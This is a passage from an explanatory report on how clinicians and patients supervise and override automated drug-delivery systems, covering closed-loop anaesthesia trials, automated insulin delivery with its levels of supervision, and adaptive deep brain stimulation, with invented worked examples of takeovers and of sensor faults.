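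The clinician changed the patient's state and left the dose to the controller, so this was neither an override nor a stop. It worked because the team compared the index with the recent doses and saw that the two were inconsistent. A device could make the same comparison automatically and sound an alarm when the measured and predicted readings diverge. The alarm would need a generous threshold, though, because the predictions were also far too high or too low in many volunteers who had no such problem.

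Another session ended early because somebody set the pump up incorrectly after loading a new syringe. The controller also could not reliably handle a long loss of the index signal. Moore and colleagues acknowledged this and described their software as one part of a larger system that was still needed. Their study shows that a learned policy could control the index fairly well in young, healthy people, with clinicians ready to step in. It provides little evidence about surgery, where patients are sicker and usually receive other drugs.

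### Evidence from surgical patients

There is now more evidence on automated anaesthesia. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. All the trials compared closed-loop control with clinicians who adjusted the drugs by hand.

Closed-loop control increased the time that BIS stayed within 10 points of the target by 17.6%. If this means percentage points, as seems likely, it amounts to about 21 minutes of a two-hour operation. Patients also spent less time with a BIS below 40, and clinicians could remove the patients' breathing tubes sooner. Time above 60 did not differ between the groups, so the reduction in very deep anaesthesia did not lead to more very light anaesthesia. The groups also did not differ in how much propofol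 they received or in their use of drugs to raise blood pressure.

The main outcome measure somewhat favours the controller, because its whole task is to keep the index near a number, while an anaesthetist may let it drift for a good reason. The earlier removal of breathing tubes is more persuasive, since the controller wasn't designed to produce it. The meta-analysis's conclusion that the systems have a superior safety profile in controlling depth is narrower than a claim that they are safer overall. Very deep anaesthesia may contribute to later complications, but when Moore and colleagues reviewed the evidence, nobody had established that it causes them.

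Eichhorn does not list manual takeovers as an outcome, so the pooled results can't show how often anaesthetists took over or how those patients fared. It is also unclear whether the time in range includes minutes when a person was controlling the pump. Future trials could easily answer both questions by reporting the number of takeovers, the reasons for them and the minutes under manual control.

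### Two trials of ciprofol in China

Shenzhen United Scheme Technology, a Chinese company, has registered two trials in which a system trained by reinforcement learning controls the dose of ciprofol, a close chemical relative of propofol. *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (AAS-GE)* involves people having an endoscopy, and *Reinforcement Learned Automated Anesthesia Systems During Painless Abortion (AAS-PA)* involves women having a surgical abortion. Both trials, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, randomly assign patients to the AI system or to an experienced anaesthetist.

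| | Endoscopy (NCT06857344) | Surgical abortion (NCT07132151) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned participants | 164 adults aged 18 to 65 | 167 women aged 18 to 45 |
| Hospitals | 5 | 8 |
| Planned dates | May to October 2025 | September 2025 to November 2027 |
| Status in August 2025 | Recruiting | Not yet recruiting |
| Main outcome | Blood oxygen saturation below 92% at any time | The same |

The dates and outcomes come from copies of the records on Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations. The endoscopy trial was due to finish in October 2025, but neither record contains results.

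In the registry record for the abortion trial, the AI adjusts the ciprofol using the patient's vital signs and depth of sedation, while the comparison group receives manual anaesthesia. This supports a more limited description than Rokach's, which calls the trial a test of "fully autonomous control" with no anaesthetist involved in the dosing decisions. An anaesthetist who doesn't make those decisions can still have the power to stop the pump, and nothing in the record suggests that the researchers have removed it. Eight hospitals are unlikely to let a machine sedate patients without someone present who could help them breathe.

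The summaries, group descriptions and entry criteria in the records don't specify who watches the patients in the AI group, who may stop the infusion, what would prompt a takeover or whether the person who takes over is an anaesthetist. The records also don't name the monitor that measures depth of sedation, so an outside reader can't tell which false readings to worry about.

Rokach also describes the algorithm as "continuously adaptive", with a policy that updates from patient feedback. This description may confuse two kinds of adaptation. Any closed-loop system adapts the dose as the patient changes. A system that keeps learning also changes its rule for choosing the dose, so the fiftieth patient may get a different dose from the first in the same situation. Moore and colleagues used reinforcement learning but fixed the policy before the first volunteer arrived, partly because they thought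 it would be easier to show an ethics committee and regulators that an unchanging policy was safe. The endoscopy record contains the phrase "trained model", which suggests that the Chinese system's policy may also have been fixed. Neither record mentions learning during the trial. If the system did keep learning, the researchers would have to decide what it should learn from an anaesthetist's interruptions.

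Somebody seems to have prepared the records hastily. Syfrah (2025) lists the duration of a colonoscopy among the secondary outcomes of the abortion trial. Both trials exclude people who are allergic to components of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that is unrelated to ciprofol despite the similar name. More seriously, the endoscopy trial's stated hypothesis is that anaesthesia by professionals is not inferior to anaesthesia by the AI, which could be true even if the AI were much worse. The company presumably meant the reverse. Given these errors, the absence of a takeover plan from the public record is only weak evidence that the protocol lacks one.

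Outsiders can't see the plan, which still matters because takeovers could affect the main outcome. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation falls to 93%, and an anaesthetist stops the pump and lifts the patient's jaw to open the airway. The saturation never drops below 92%, so the trial records no low oxygen and the case counts in the AI's favour. The company should therefore publish the number of takeovers next to the main result.

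The trials are also too small to rule out rare but serious harms. With about 82 patients in the endoscopy trial's AI group, the true rate of a serious harm could be as high as 3.7% even if no patient in that group experienced it. The trials exclude people with high blood pressure, diabetes or sleep apnoea, so good results would be weak evidence of how those patients would fare, and sleep apnoea in particular makes sedation riskier.

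### SEDASYS and its conditions of use

SEDASYS, an earlier endoscopy machine made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, gave propofol during colonoscopies and upper digestive tract examinations and came with explicit conditions for supervision. The FDA rejected it in 2010 but approved it in May 2013, after the company appealed.

SEDASYS was approved for light to moderate sedation in relatively healthy adults. The endoscopist's team could run the machine without an anaesthetist at the bedside, but an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available to help or advise. The machine monitored the patient's oxygen level and breathing, and reduced or stopped the propofol when it detected signs of too much sedation. It also regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. This test is cruder than a brain-activity index but more direct, because a patient who squeezes on request is conscious.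 It doesn't work for general anaesthesia, because patients are not supposed to be able to respond.

Having an anaesthetist "immediately available" is a weaker safeguard than having one in the room, and how much weaker depends on how long she takes to arrive. She may take twenty seconds from next door, but if she is helping with an emergency on another floor, the endoscopist and the nurse have to keep the patient breathing until she comes. A trial that adopts the SEDASYS arrangement should specify a maximum arrival time and test it with unannounced drills.

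Johnson & Johnson announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling the machine because of poor sales. Anaesthetists had opposed it at first, and many endoscopists prefer deeper sedation than it was allowed to provide. The withdrawal was a commercial decision, so it is poor evidence that automated sedation is unsafe. But it suggests that the conditions that make a device safe enough to approve can also make it less attractive to buy, because a hospital saves less money by replacing the anaesthetist at the bedside if it must still keep one nearby.

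### When the algorithm only advises

*AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia (RL-PRAIS PoC)*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a planned trial at Beijing Tsinghua Chang Gung Hospital. A reinforcement learning system will suggest doses of propofol and the opioid remifentanil on a screen, and the anaesthetist may follow or ignore each suggestion. The researchers plan to enrol 40 patients and compare how long the bispectral index (BIS), a measure of anaesthetic depth, stays between 40 and 60 with and without the advice.

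This trial and the ciprofol trials differ in practice when the anaesthetist is distracted. Under closed-loop control, a false reading can raise the dose while she is looking elsewhere. With an advisory system, the pump stays at the rate she last chose, which may become wrong as the operation continues but won't rise by itself. However, a good recommendation also has no effect until she notices it.

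*Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026) provides some evidence of how often the anaesthetist might disagree with an AI system. It compared the recommendations of a different system, which uses neural networks and fixed rules, with what anaesthetists had done in 1,008 operations at six Chinese hospitals. The system only analysed old records, so it did not affect anyone's treatment. Its decisions to adjust propofol matched the anaesthetists' 91% of the time, but agreement on whether to raise or lower the dose was only 69%.

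The gap was larger for drugs that control heart rate and blood pressure. The system recommended them 2,167 times, while the anaesthetists gave them 698 times. The system followed numerical thresholds, such as recommending a drug whenever the heart rate reached 90, whereas an anaesthetist might reasonably wait if she knew the surgeon was about to stop pulling on something. The researchers deliberately didn't ask experts to judge who was right, so some of the extra recommendations may have been for problems that busy anaesthetists missed. But if the system had controlled the pumps and syringes, patients would have received about three times as many of these doses unless somebody intervened.

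### A takeover, step by step

In this invented example, a 70-kilogram patient is having a colonoscopy and breathing without a ventilator. A controller with the same infusion rates as the Stanford one is giving propofol with a BIS target of 60. Then muscle activity in the patient's face begins to raise the BIS reading.

| Minute | BIS on the screen | Propofol rate (ml per minute) | Dose over the next minute (mg) |
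|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 68 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 74 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 76 | 4 | 40 |

At minute 4, the monitor that measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath shows a flat line. The anaesthetist looks at the patient's chest, which isn't moving. The oxygen saturation is still 97% because the blood and lungs hold a small reserve of oxygen, so an anaesthetist who relied on that number would respond later.

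To stop the infusion, the physician presses stop on the pump itself and checks that automatic control is off. If she only set the rate to zero, a controller that updates the rate every five seconds could restart the infusion almost immediately. If another fluid is running through the same tube, she also clamps or disconnects the propofol line, because that fluid could wash the remaining drug into the vein.

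**Support breathing.** The anaesthetist asks the endoscopist to pause, tilts the patient's head back, lifts the jaw and gives oxygen. If the patient still doesn't breathe, she pushes air into the lungs with a mask and bag. Propofol has no antidote, so stopping the pump does not remove the drug already in the body. In the time budget for blood-pressure drugs, staff had to wait for the drug to wear off before the danger passed. Here the anaesthetist can breathe for the patient in the meantime, so the critical interval is the time until somebody does. A remote stop button cannot do this, which is the strongest reason to have a person with airway skills in the room.

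Once air is moving in and out of the patient's lungs, the physician or a nurse checks the dose log. The patient received 97.5 milligrams in four minutes, compared with the 30 milligrams the original rate would have delivered. Of this, 70 milligrams went in during the last two minutes and has probably not reached its peak effect. The patient is therefore likely to become more deeply unconscious before getting better, and the physician should expect to support breathing for several more minutes. The log also shows that the index kept rising as the dose increased, even though the patient lay still and then stopped breathing, so a false reading probably caused the increase.

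The anaesthetist treats the patient manually. Propofol lowers blood pressure, so she checks it and gives fluid or a drug to raise it if necessary. As the propofol wears off, the patient may start to move with the endoscope still inside. The endoscopist can remove it, or the anaesthetist can continue the sedation with small doses, judging each by how the patient responds and ignoring the index until she trusts it again.

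The order of events would differ for a paralysed patient on a ventilator. The ventilator would already be supporting breathing, and the main danger after a stop would be that the patient wakes up. The anaesthetist would need to replace the automatic infusion immediately, either with propofol at a rate she chose or with an anaesthetic gas. A stopped pump is not a safe state for such patients, and the device should fall back to a rate that she has approved in advance.

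Before switching the controller back on, the anaesthetist should know why it failed and have corrected the cause, for instance by replacing or repositioning the sensor. The patient should be breathing steadily, and the index should match what she sees. She also has to allow for her own doses, which a controller like the Stanford one would not account for because it uses only the index and its recent trend. Waiting at least three minutes after the last manual dose would usually give it time to reach its peak effect. If the colonoscopy has only ten minutes left, she may as well keep dosing by hand.

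## Automated insulin delivery supervised from a distance

If an anaesthesia pump gives too much propofol, someone in the room can stop it and breathe for the patient. An insulin pump in a home trial might give too much at three in the morning, when the participant is asleep and the treating physician is probably asleep several miles away. The physician can then intervene only if somebody notices the problem and can wake the participant.

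### The sensor, the controller and the pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it every day. An automated system has a glucose sensor with a fine filament under the skin, a pump that pushes insulin through a thin tube into the tissue, and a controller on a phone or inside the pump.

The intensive care patients described earlier received insulin through a drip, straight into the blood. Insulin delivered under the skin takes time to be absorbed, and the sensor's reading lags behind blood glucose. The review *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* gives these delays as one reason developers came to prefer model predictive control to the three-term formula used in the blood-pressure pump. The formula reacts after glucose has changed, while model predictive control forecasts glucose and can cut the insulin rate before glucose is low.

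These systems can't forecast meals, though. Glucose from a meal usually arrives faster than insulin delivered under the skin can act on it, so most systems are *hybrid*. They adjust the background insulin automatically but rely on the user to announce each meal. *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults* explains that announcing meals only partly makes up for the slow insulin.

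Software can try to detect meals instead. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that recognises a meal from glucose readings and doses for it. It detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes, but 16.6% of its detections were false and would prompt insulin when nobody had eaten.

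### The patient as the first overseer

Once a trial leaves the hospital, the participant is the first person who can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses automated insulin delivery as an example in its general framework for human oversight. The user, sometimes with a parent or school nurse, watches the system in real time and can override a suggested dose, change the target or switch off automation. Clinicians review the accumulated data, routinely every quarter, and adjust the settings, so a physician who previously approved each dose may now review three months of doses at once.

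Participants know things that a bedside nurse would have to ask about, such as whether they finished dinner or are about to go for a run. They may also feel shaky or sweaty before the sensor shows a fall in glucose. But if the system delivers too much insulin, the resulting low glucose can cloud their thinking and, if severe, cause seizures or unconsciousness, so they become less able to stop the pump as the need to stop it grows. The system also runs all night, while they are asleep.

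Patients, like supervisors, may stop checking a reliable system. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, a home trial in adults, participants reported high trust in the system, and most agreed that they spent less time managing their diabetes. Saving that time is much of the reason for having such a device, but someone who trusts it might ignore feeling odd because the screen looks fine. Gaube and colleagues list this risk along with alarm fatigue, but their framework is based on expert discussions, so it can't show how often patients miss errors.

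Before the participant goes home, the physician can reduce these risks by choosing people who can respond and training them. The FDA's 2012 guidance on trials of artificial pancreas systems recommends starting with adults who have used a pump for more than six months and are willing to check their blood with a finger prick at least four times a day. It recommends adults partly because they can respond to device problems. These criteria are sensible, but they select good supervisors. A system that does well with them might do worse with a newly diagnosed teenager who ignores alarms.

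### From the hospital to the hotel to the home

The guidance relaxes supervision in stages but doesn't fix the number of patients or days for each. A sponsor with good evidence from elsewhere may skip a stage.

| Setting | Who can step in | What the sponsor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or research centre | A medical team close by | Whether the idea works, and how the system handles meals, exercise, blocked tubing and component errors |
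| Hotel, diabetes camp or dormitory | Staff on site | How the system copes with prolonged exercise, missed meals and the full life of its disposable parts |
| Home, school or work | The participant or a carer | Whether the finished device is safe and effective in ordinary life |

Before a trial moves to a less supervised setting outside the hospital, the FDA expects the sponsor to show that the system can identify and compensate for sensor errors, not just that it achieves good average glucose. Before an unsupervised trial, it also recommends testing whether people can use the device safely in simulated conditions. It asks for less in early hospital studies, when a physician is watching. For example, these studies need only a limited analysis of how the controller's adjustable settings affect the dose.

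Developers broadly followed this path. In 2010, an early trial tested a device that delivers insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, on six adults for 48 hours. *Coming of age*, a review of the field, lists a later trial in which 56 children and adolescents at a diabetes camp used a closed-loop system for one night. They had 7 episodes of low glucose, compared with 22 when they used a sensor and pump without automatic control.

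Supervised hotel studies let researchers test mistakes that would be too risky to test at home. In *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm*, 12 adults spent 54 hours under supervision while researchers tested the system with a meal dose 30% too large and with a missed meal dose. Participants spent no more time with low glucose after the oversized dose than after the correct one. This suggests that the controller can compensate for a moderate human error by reducing the insulin that follows, but 12 people are too few to confirm it. A second study, *Safety and Performance of the Omnipod Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, included 15 children and lasted 96 hours in a supervised hotel or rental home, with unrestricted meals and daily exercise.

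The home trials got longer. *2 month evening and night closed-loop glucose control in patients* (Kropff, Del Favero and colleagues, 2015) reported a test of automatic control at home from dinner until morning. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) reported a six-month trial.

*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* shows that developers may give up some aggressive control when they remove supervision. Its 36 adults used the system at home for 12 days without remote monitoring, and the researchers made the controller less aggressive than their earlier version for safety. Median time in the usual target range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, still rose from 61% to 69%, and time below it fell from 3.5% to 1.6%. But automatic control was working only 90.2% of the time, so participants still had to know how to manage by themselves for an average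 of nearly two and a half hours a day.

### A false high reading at night

The FDA warns that marketed glucose sensors sometimes report glucose far above or below its true level, or show it rising while it is falling. They can also stop reporting for hours. Sleeping on a sensor can compress the tissue around it and cause falsely low readings. The controller then withholds insulin and glucose drifts up, which is usually tolerable for a while. A falsely high reading is more dangerous because the controller gives insulin the person doesn't need.

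The guidance suggests testing for this by typing false readings into the system. Sponsors should test at both low and high glucose, because the same error has different effects. If the sensor reads 5 mmol/L too high when the true value is 15, the person probably needs extra insulin anyway, but when the true value is 5, extra insulin could be disastrous.

Insulin that has entered the body but not yet acted, and that stopping the pump can't remove, is called *insulin on board*. If each dose acts evenly over four hours, then

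insulin on board = sum of [dose × (1 − hours since dose ÷ 4)]

counting only doses from the last four hours. A dose of 2 units given an hour ago leaves 1.5 units on board. Real insulin has little effect at first, acts most strongly after an hour or two and then tails off, so a device would use a curve instead of a straight line.

In an invented example, a false high reading makes the controller give a sleeping woman 3 units too many just before 2 a.m. Her true glucose is 7.0 mmol/L. Each unit lowers it by 2 mmol/L, and she normally needs 1 unit an hour to keep it steady. The table shows what happens if she wakes at different times and suspends the pump without eating anything.

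| Pump suspended | True glucose then | Excess insulin on board | Lowest glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | 7.0 | 3 units | 4.8 |
| 3 a.m. | 5.5 | 2.25 units | 3.3 |
| 4 a.m. | 4.0 | 1.5 units | 2.0 |

Suspension helps because it withholds her background insulin, but its effect is delayed by the time that insulin would have taken to act. Stopping immediately is just enough to keep her glucose from going low. If the stop comes an hour late, her glucose goes low, and if it comes two hours late, she could lose consciousness. At 4 a.m. her glucose is still in the target range, so even a finger prick would give a normal result. To judge the danger, she needs to see the insulin on board as well as the glucose.

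If she stops the pump late, she also has to eat. Assuming 5 grams of sugar raises her glucose by 1 mmol/L, 15 grams at 4 a.m. would raise her lowest glucose level from 2.0 to about 5.0 mmol/L. If she can't swallow safely, someone else has to give her glucagon, which makes the liver release stored glucose.

A two-hormone device can deliver glucagon automatically. *Efficacy and safety of the artificial pancreas in the paediatric population* describes a five-day outpatient trial in which such a device reduced low glucose in 20 adults and 32 adolescents. According to *Current treatment options and challenges in patients with Type 1 diabetes*, the device's drawbacks are that it requires a second pump and that evidence is lacking about giving glucagon continuously for years. A glucagon pump could also fail to help in the example above, because the controller would not activate it if it estimated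 that her glucose was high.

The pump can't stay off for long either. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Insulin is also more likely to crystallise in the tube when it isn't flowing, so the pump may be blocked when it restarts. The FDA recommends bench testing for such blockages over twice the longest suspension the system allows. The device should also remind the user to restart the pump before the suspension becomes unsafe.

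### What remote staff can see

A nurse watching the woman's readings from a control room would have seen the same false number that the controller received. In a hospital study, staff can compare the sensor with laboratory blood measurements, which the guidance recommends taking frequently. At home, no staff are present to take these measurements, so the sensor can be checked only if the participant pricks a finger.

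Remote monitoring is more useful when the sensor is accurate and the participant doesn't respond. It can also reveal a lost signal. If the screen shows insulin delivery as well as glucose, it can reveal a dose that keeps rising in a participant who is asleep and hasn't eaten.

A protocol has to specify how staff respond when a participant's glucose falls too low. In a hypothetical plan, a nurse on call phones the participant if glucose stays below 3.0 mmol/L for ten minutes. If nobody answers within five minutes, she calls a relative, and after ten more she calls an ambulance, which takes fifteen minutes to arrive. Help reaches the participant 40 minutes after glucose first fell below 3.0. For people who live alone, a sponsor could set the first threshold higher or require somebody to stay with them for the first few nights. The plan should also specify when the nurse must tell the participant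 to switch off automatic control and who decides when it can resume.

Supervision can protect a trial's participants but also distort its results. *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* points out that in an earlier five-day trial of a two-hormone system, staff directly supervised participants during the closed-loop period but not during the comparison period. Some of the reduction in low glucose may therefore have come from the supervision.

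Later evidence suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on supervision. *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes*, a meta-analysis, found that automated systems increased time in range by 10.67 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day, in trials where participants lived normally without supervision. The increase was 10.42 points when the analysis excluded only the camp trials, but some trials counted towards both figures, so the results were bound to be fairly similar. Time in range is also a poor measure of the rare emergencies that remote staff are there to prevent.

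A direct test would give the same people the same device with and without monitoring. *The Monitoring Study*, listed as completed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, used this design. It was planned for 25 adults and covered two versions of the bionic pancreas and ordinary pump treatment. It could show whether people behave differently when they know someone is watching, for instance by taking fewer precautions before bed. A study would need far more than 25 people to show whether monitoring prevents seizures.

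### The Virginia neural-network trial

Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested a controller that replaces most of the usual calculation with a neural network. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used this controller and the university's established model predictive controller in random order at a hotel. Each session lasted 20 hours and included an 18-hour experiment, with the same meals and activities in both sessions. The network kept glucose in range 86% of the time and the established controller 87%, according to UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. The network needed about a sixth of the computing power, so it could potentially run inside a small pump.

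The trial had several safeguards besides the supervised setting. According to the consent form, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the study phone allowed remote monitoring of the pump and sensor, and 49 people had already used the comparison controller under supervision in hotels. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* shows that everyone enrolled had to be already using a commercial automated system. The researchers excluded anyone who had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the past year, or who had recently had ketoacidosis.

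The network was also built to imitate a known controller. This makes it easier to check than software that develops its own policy, because engineers can run the network and the controller on the same readings and compare the doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, describes such a check on a later, smaller network that six adults used for a week in ordinary life. For 99% of the small automatic doses, the network came within about 0.03 units of the original controller, and it never deviated when glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L. If the system chose a dose every five minutes, the other 1% would amount to about three doses a day, and their size matters more to safety than the average agreement does.

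Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia centre, hopes that neural networks will let the system learn from its wearer's data. This would make oversight harder, because once the network's doses are meant to differ from the original controller's, a difference could be an improvement or a fault. A separate safety layer would then be more valuable. In U.S. Pharmacist's *New Intervention Improves Glycemic Coverage*, Kovatchev describes one in another of the group's systems, a module dedicated to preventing low glucose.

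The hotel trial can't establish that the network is as safe as the controller it copies. According to its registration, the trial was too small to test formally whether the network was no worse, even on time in range. It is much less able to detect rare harms, because the 15 participants spent a total of 270 hours, or about 11 days, under the network's control. If people using the established controller had one severe low every ten years, and the network made such events ten times as common, the chance of seeing none in 11 days would still be about 97%.

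The trial also provides little evidence about override. Staff were on hand, the participants were experienced, and 20 hours is too short for anyone to become complacent or for a sensor to reach the end of its life. The result justifies a longer trial with less supervision, and the week at home was a reasonable next step, but the system needs a tested way to stop it before participants take it home.

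### The iLet and deliberate limits on control

The iLet bionic pancreas needs only the user's body weight to start and makes all insulin dosing decisions itself, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a collection of conference abstracts. Users announce meals but don't count carbohydrates. If they disagree with a dose, they can't enter a different one, but they can still disconnect the pump.

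The best argument for this design is that people often make dosing worse when they override the system, as noted earlier. A worried user may keep adding insulin before the first dose has had time to act. Because the iLet chooses every dose, its record of insulin on board is also complete, except for any separate injections. The iLet could also help people who find carbohydrate counting too difficult or tiring, who may have the most to gain from automation.

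Evidence comes from an extension of the device's pivotal trial, the main study of its safety and effectiveness. The original trial assigned 107 people to continue their usual care for 13 weeks, and 90 of them then used the insulin-only version of the device for another 13 weeks. Their average glucose and HbA1c fell, and they spent more time in the target glucose range. They also spent less time with low glucose, although this reduction was statistically significant only in children.

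Serious harms were rare in both periods. One adult had two episodes of severe low blood sugar during usual care and two more on the device. One child developed ketoacidosis on the device after the infusion set (the tube and needle that carry the insulin) failed, and nobody developed it during usual care. With 90 people followed for three months each, these counts are too small to show whether the device makes either harm more or less likely. The extension also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from extra attention or the enthusiasm of the people who chose to continue.

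The ketoacidosis case shows that a designer cannot remove the user entirely. The controller can increase the dose, but no insulin reaches the body if the tube has come out. Somebody has to notice the rising glucose, replace the infusion set and perhaps inject insulin by hand. People who have stopped making dosing decisions may be less prepared to do this, so training for such a device should concentrate on handling failures.

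The first argument against the limit is that users may know their insulin needs are about to change before their glucose shows it. A runner may want less insulin an hour before a race, when her glucose still looks normal. A person recovering from a stomach bug may know that dinner won't stay down. In a trial, the limit also raises a question of consent, because it seems wrong to ask participants to act as their own first line of defence while denying them the most direct way to correct a dose.

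The open-source systems that people with diabetes have built for themselves are evidence that wide user control can work. They let users adjust a great deal, and *Fully closed-loop systems* reports that studies in everyday life consistently find better glucose control without more low glucose. A randomised trial also supported their safety, and American regulators have cleared an algorithm that came out of the community that builds them. But people who build or seek out these systems are probably more skilled and motivated than average, so the results don't show that everyone would benefit from the same control.

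These arguments conflict less if a device treats extra insulin and reduced insulin differently. Extra insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours, while an hour with less insulin usually causes only high glucose. A device could restrict participants' power to add doses but always let them reduce or suspend delivery. They could then no longer stack correction doses, but they would keep the most urgent safety control. The device would need to limit how long a reduction or suspension lasts and sound an alarm before resuming delivery, in case the participant had a good reason to keep the pump off.

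## Adaptive deep brain stimulation

A person who distrusts their brain stimulator can't pull out a tube, as they could with an insulin pump, because the whole control loop is under the skin. A battery-powered generator, usually in the chest, connects by wires to electrodes deep in the brain. The patient can control the device only with a handset or, on some models, a magnet, and the treating physician may not see them for months.

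Deep brain stimulation (DBS) delivers small electrical pulses day and night. In Parkinson's disease it reduces stiffness, slowness and tremor. Most patients also take levodopa, a drug that replaces missing dopamine and wears off between doses. Neurologists call hours of good symptom control "on" time and hours of poor control "off" time. Too much treatment can cause dyskinesia, or involuntary movements.

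Adaptive DBS adjusts the current as the patient's brain activity changes, whereas conventional DBS keeps it constant. The FDA approved an adaptive mode for Medtronic's Percept stimulators in February 2025. According to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the software was already installed but disabled in existing implants, so patients can start automatic control without another operation.

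### A threshold rule for the current

The electrodes that deliver the pulses also record the electrical rhythms of nearby brain cells. In many people with Parkinson's, rhythms in the beta band (about 13 to 30 cycles a second) grow stronger when levodopa wears off and weaken when the drug or stimulation takes effect. A strong beta signal therefore suggests the patient needs more stimulation.

Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how the Percept uses this signal. It samples the recording 250 times a second, measures the strength of a narrow band around the patient's strongest rhythm, and compares the result with thresholds set by a clinician. The "dual threshold" mode follows this rule:

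- If the signal is above the upper threshold, raise the current, but not beyond the upper limit.
- If the signal is between the thresholds, keep the current where it is.
- If the signal is below the lower threshold, reduce the current, but not beyond the lower limit.

The clinician first chooses upper and lower limits for the stimulation current. The upper limit is the highest safe current that controls symptoms with minimal side effects, and the lower limit is the lowest current that still controls symptoms while the patient is on medication. The thresholds then come from the patient's signal off medication. The signal's average at the lower current limit becomes the upper threshold, and its average at the upper current limit becomes the lower threshold.

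Suppose the current is limited to between 2 and 3 milliamps, and the signal averages 1.8 microvolts at 2 milliamps and 1.0 at 3. When levodopa wears off in the afternoon, the signal rises to 2.1 and the current starts to climb. By default, the current takes two and a half minutes to climb from the lower limit to the upper. After the next tablet, the signal drops below 1.0 and the current falls back over about five minutes.

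The "single threshold" mode moves the current between its lower and upper limits in a quarter of a second. Its designers wanted to shorten bursts of beta activity that last more than half a second.

Both modes depend on a signal of around a millionth of a volt, which the heartbeat and body movements can contaminate. If dyskinesia produces a false beta signal, the implant may raise the current and make the dyskinesia worse, until the current reaches its upper limit. Averaging and short delays filter out some of this interference. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) consider the existing safeguards inadequate against interference from movement in their review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. They also note that beta activity does not track tremor, so a patient whose hand starts to shake badly may get no extra stimulation. A second implanted stimulator can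 cause false readings in a similar way, and the labelling instructs clinicians not to use the adaptive mode in patients who have two.

### Fixed rules and learned signals

The Percept's current changes all day, but its thresholds and limits stay the same until a clinician changes them. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a study of walking problems that also used a single-threshold rule, but applied it to the length of each patient's beta bursts. The results were equivalent to those of constant stimulation.

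The NeuroPace RNS System, an implant for epilepsy, detects patterns that suggest a seizure and responds with short bursts of stimulation. According to Marks and colleagues, some of its detection thresholds adjust themselves to the patient's recent brain activity. This adaptation is limited because a clinician still chooses the patterns and the response.

In a 2024 trial in *Nature Medicine*, Oehrn and colleagues used each participant's data to find the brain activity that best tracked that person's medication state and remaining symptoms, and chose it as the control signal. The best signal was a gamma-band rhythm, faster than beta, that synchronises with the stimulation. It tends to be strong when levodopa is working, so the controller has to respond in the opposite direction from one that follows beta. A clinician reading the log therefore needs to know which signal the implant is using.

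HMP Global Learning Network's *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Shows Promise in Enhancing Parkinson Disease Treatment* describes the trial as a blinded, randomised crossover pilot. It had four participants, according to Omnicuris, and each received both adaptive stimulation and constant stimulation that clinicians had already optimised. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that adaptive stimulation significantly reduced the time with bothersome movement symptoms without worsening other symptoms. NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024) reports that quality of life also improved, but cautions that the results need to be confirmed in larger groups.

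Blinding makes the benefit more credible, since expectation can strongly affect Parkinson's symptoms. But four people are far too few to establish safety.

Responsive stimulation for depression is at an even earlier stage. In 2021, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating a woman whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. They programmed a NeuroPace implant to detect a pattern of activity in her amygdala that accompanied her symptoms, and to stimulate another part of her brain when the pattern appeared. Her depression improved quickly. The case shows that the method can work but doesn't establish how often it does.

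Researchers have so far mostly used machine learning to find signals and analyse recordings outside the implant. Marks and colleagues describe a NeuroPace database that pools data from many patients. Researchers could use it to improve the control rules and send updates to implants. In April 2026, Koeglsperger and colleagues still described the usual controllers as single or dual threshold. They mentioned AI as a possible way to filter out false signals, if the benefit justifies the extra hardware and computing. Simple rules make oversight easier because a physician who knows the two thresholds and two limits can predict what the device will do. With a learned controller, she would have to rely more on the limits.

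### The ADAPT-PD trial

The main evidence for the Percept's adaptive mode comes from ADAPT-PD, which enrolled 85 people at ten centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. All already had the implant and were stable on constant stimulation. They spent about a month on their usual settings, and clinicians then took up to two months to adjust the adaptive modes. People who tolerated both modes used each for 30 days in random order, while those who tolerated only one used that one.

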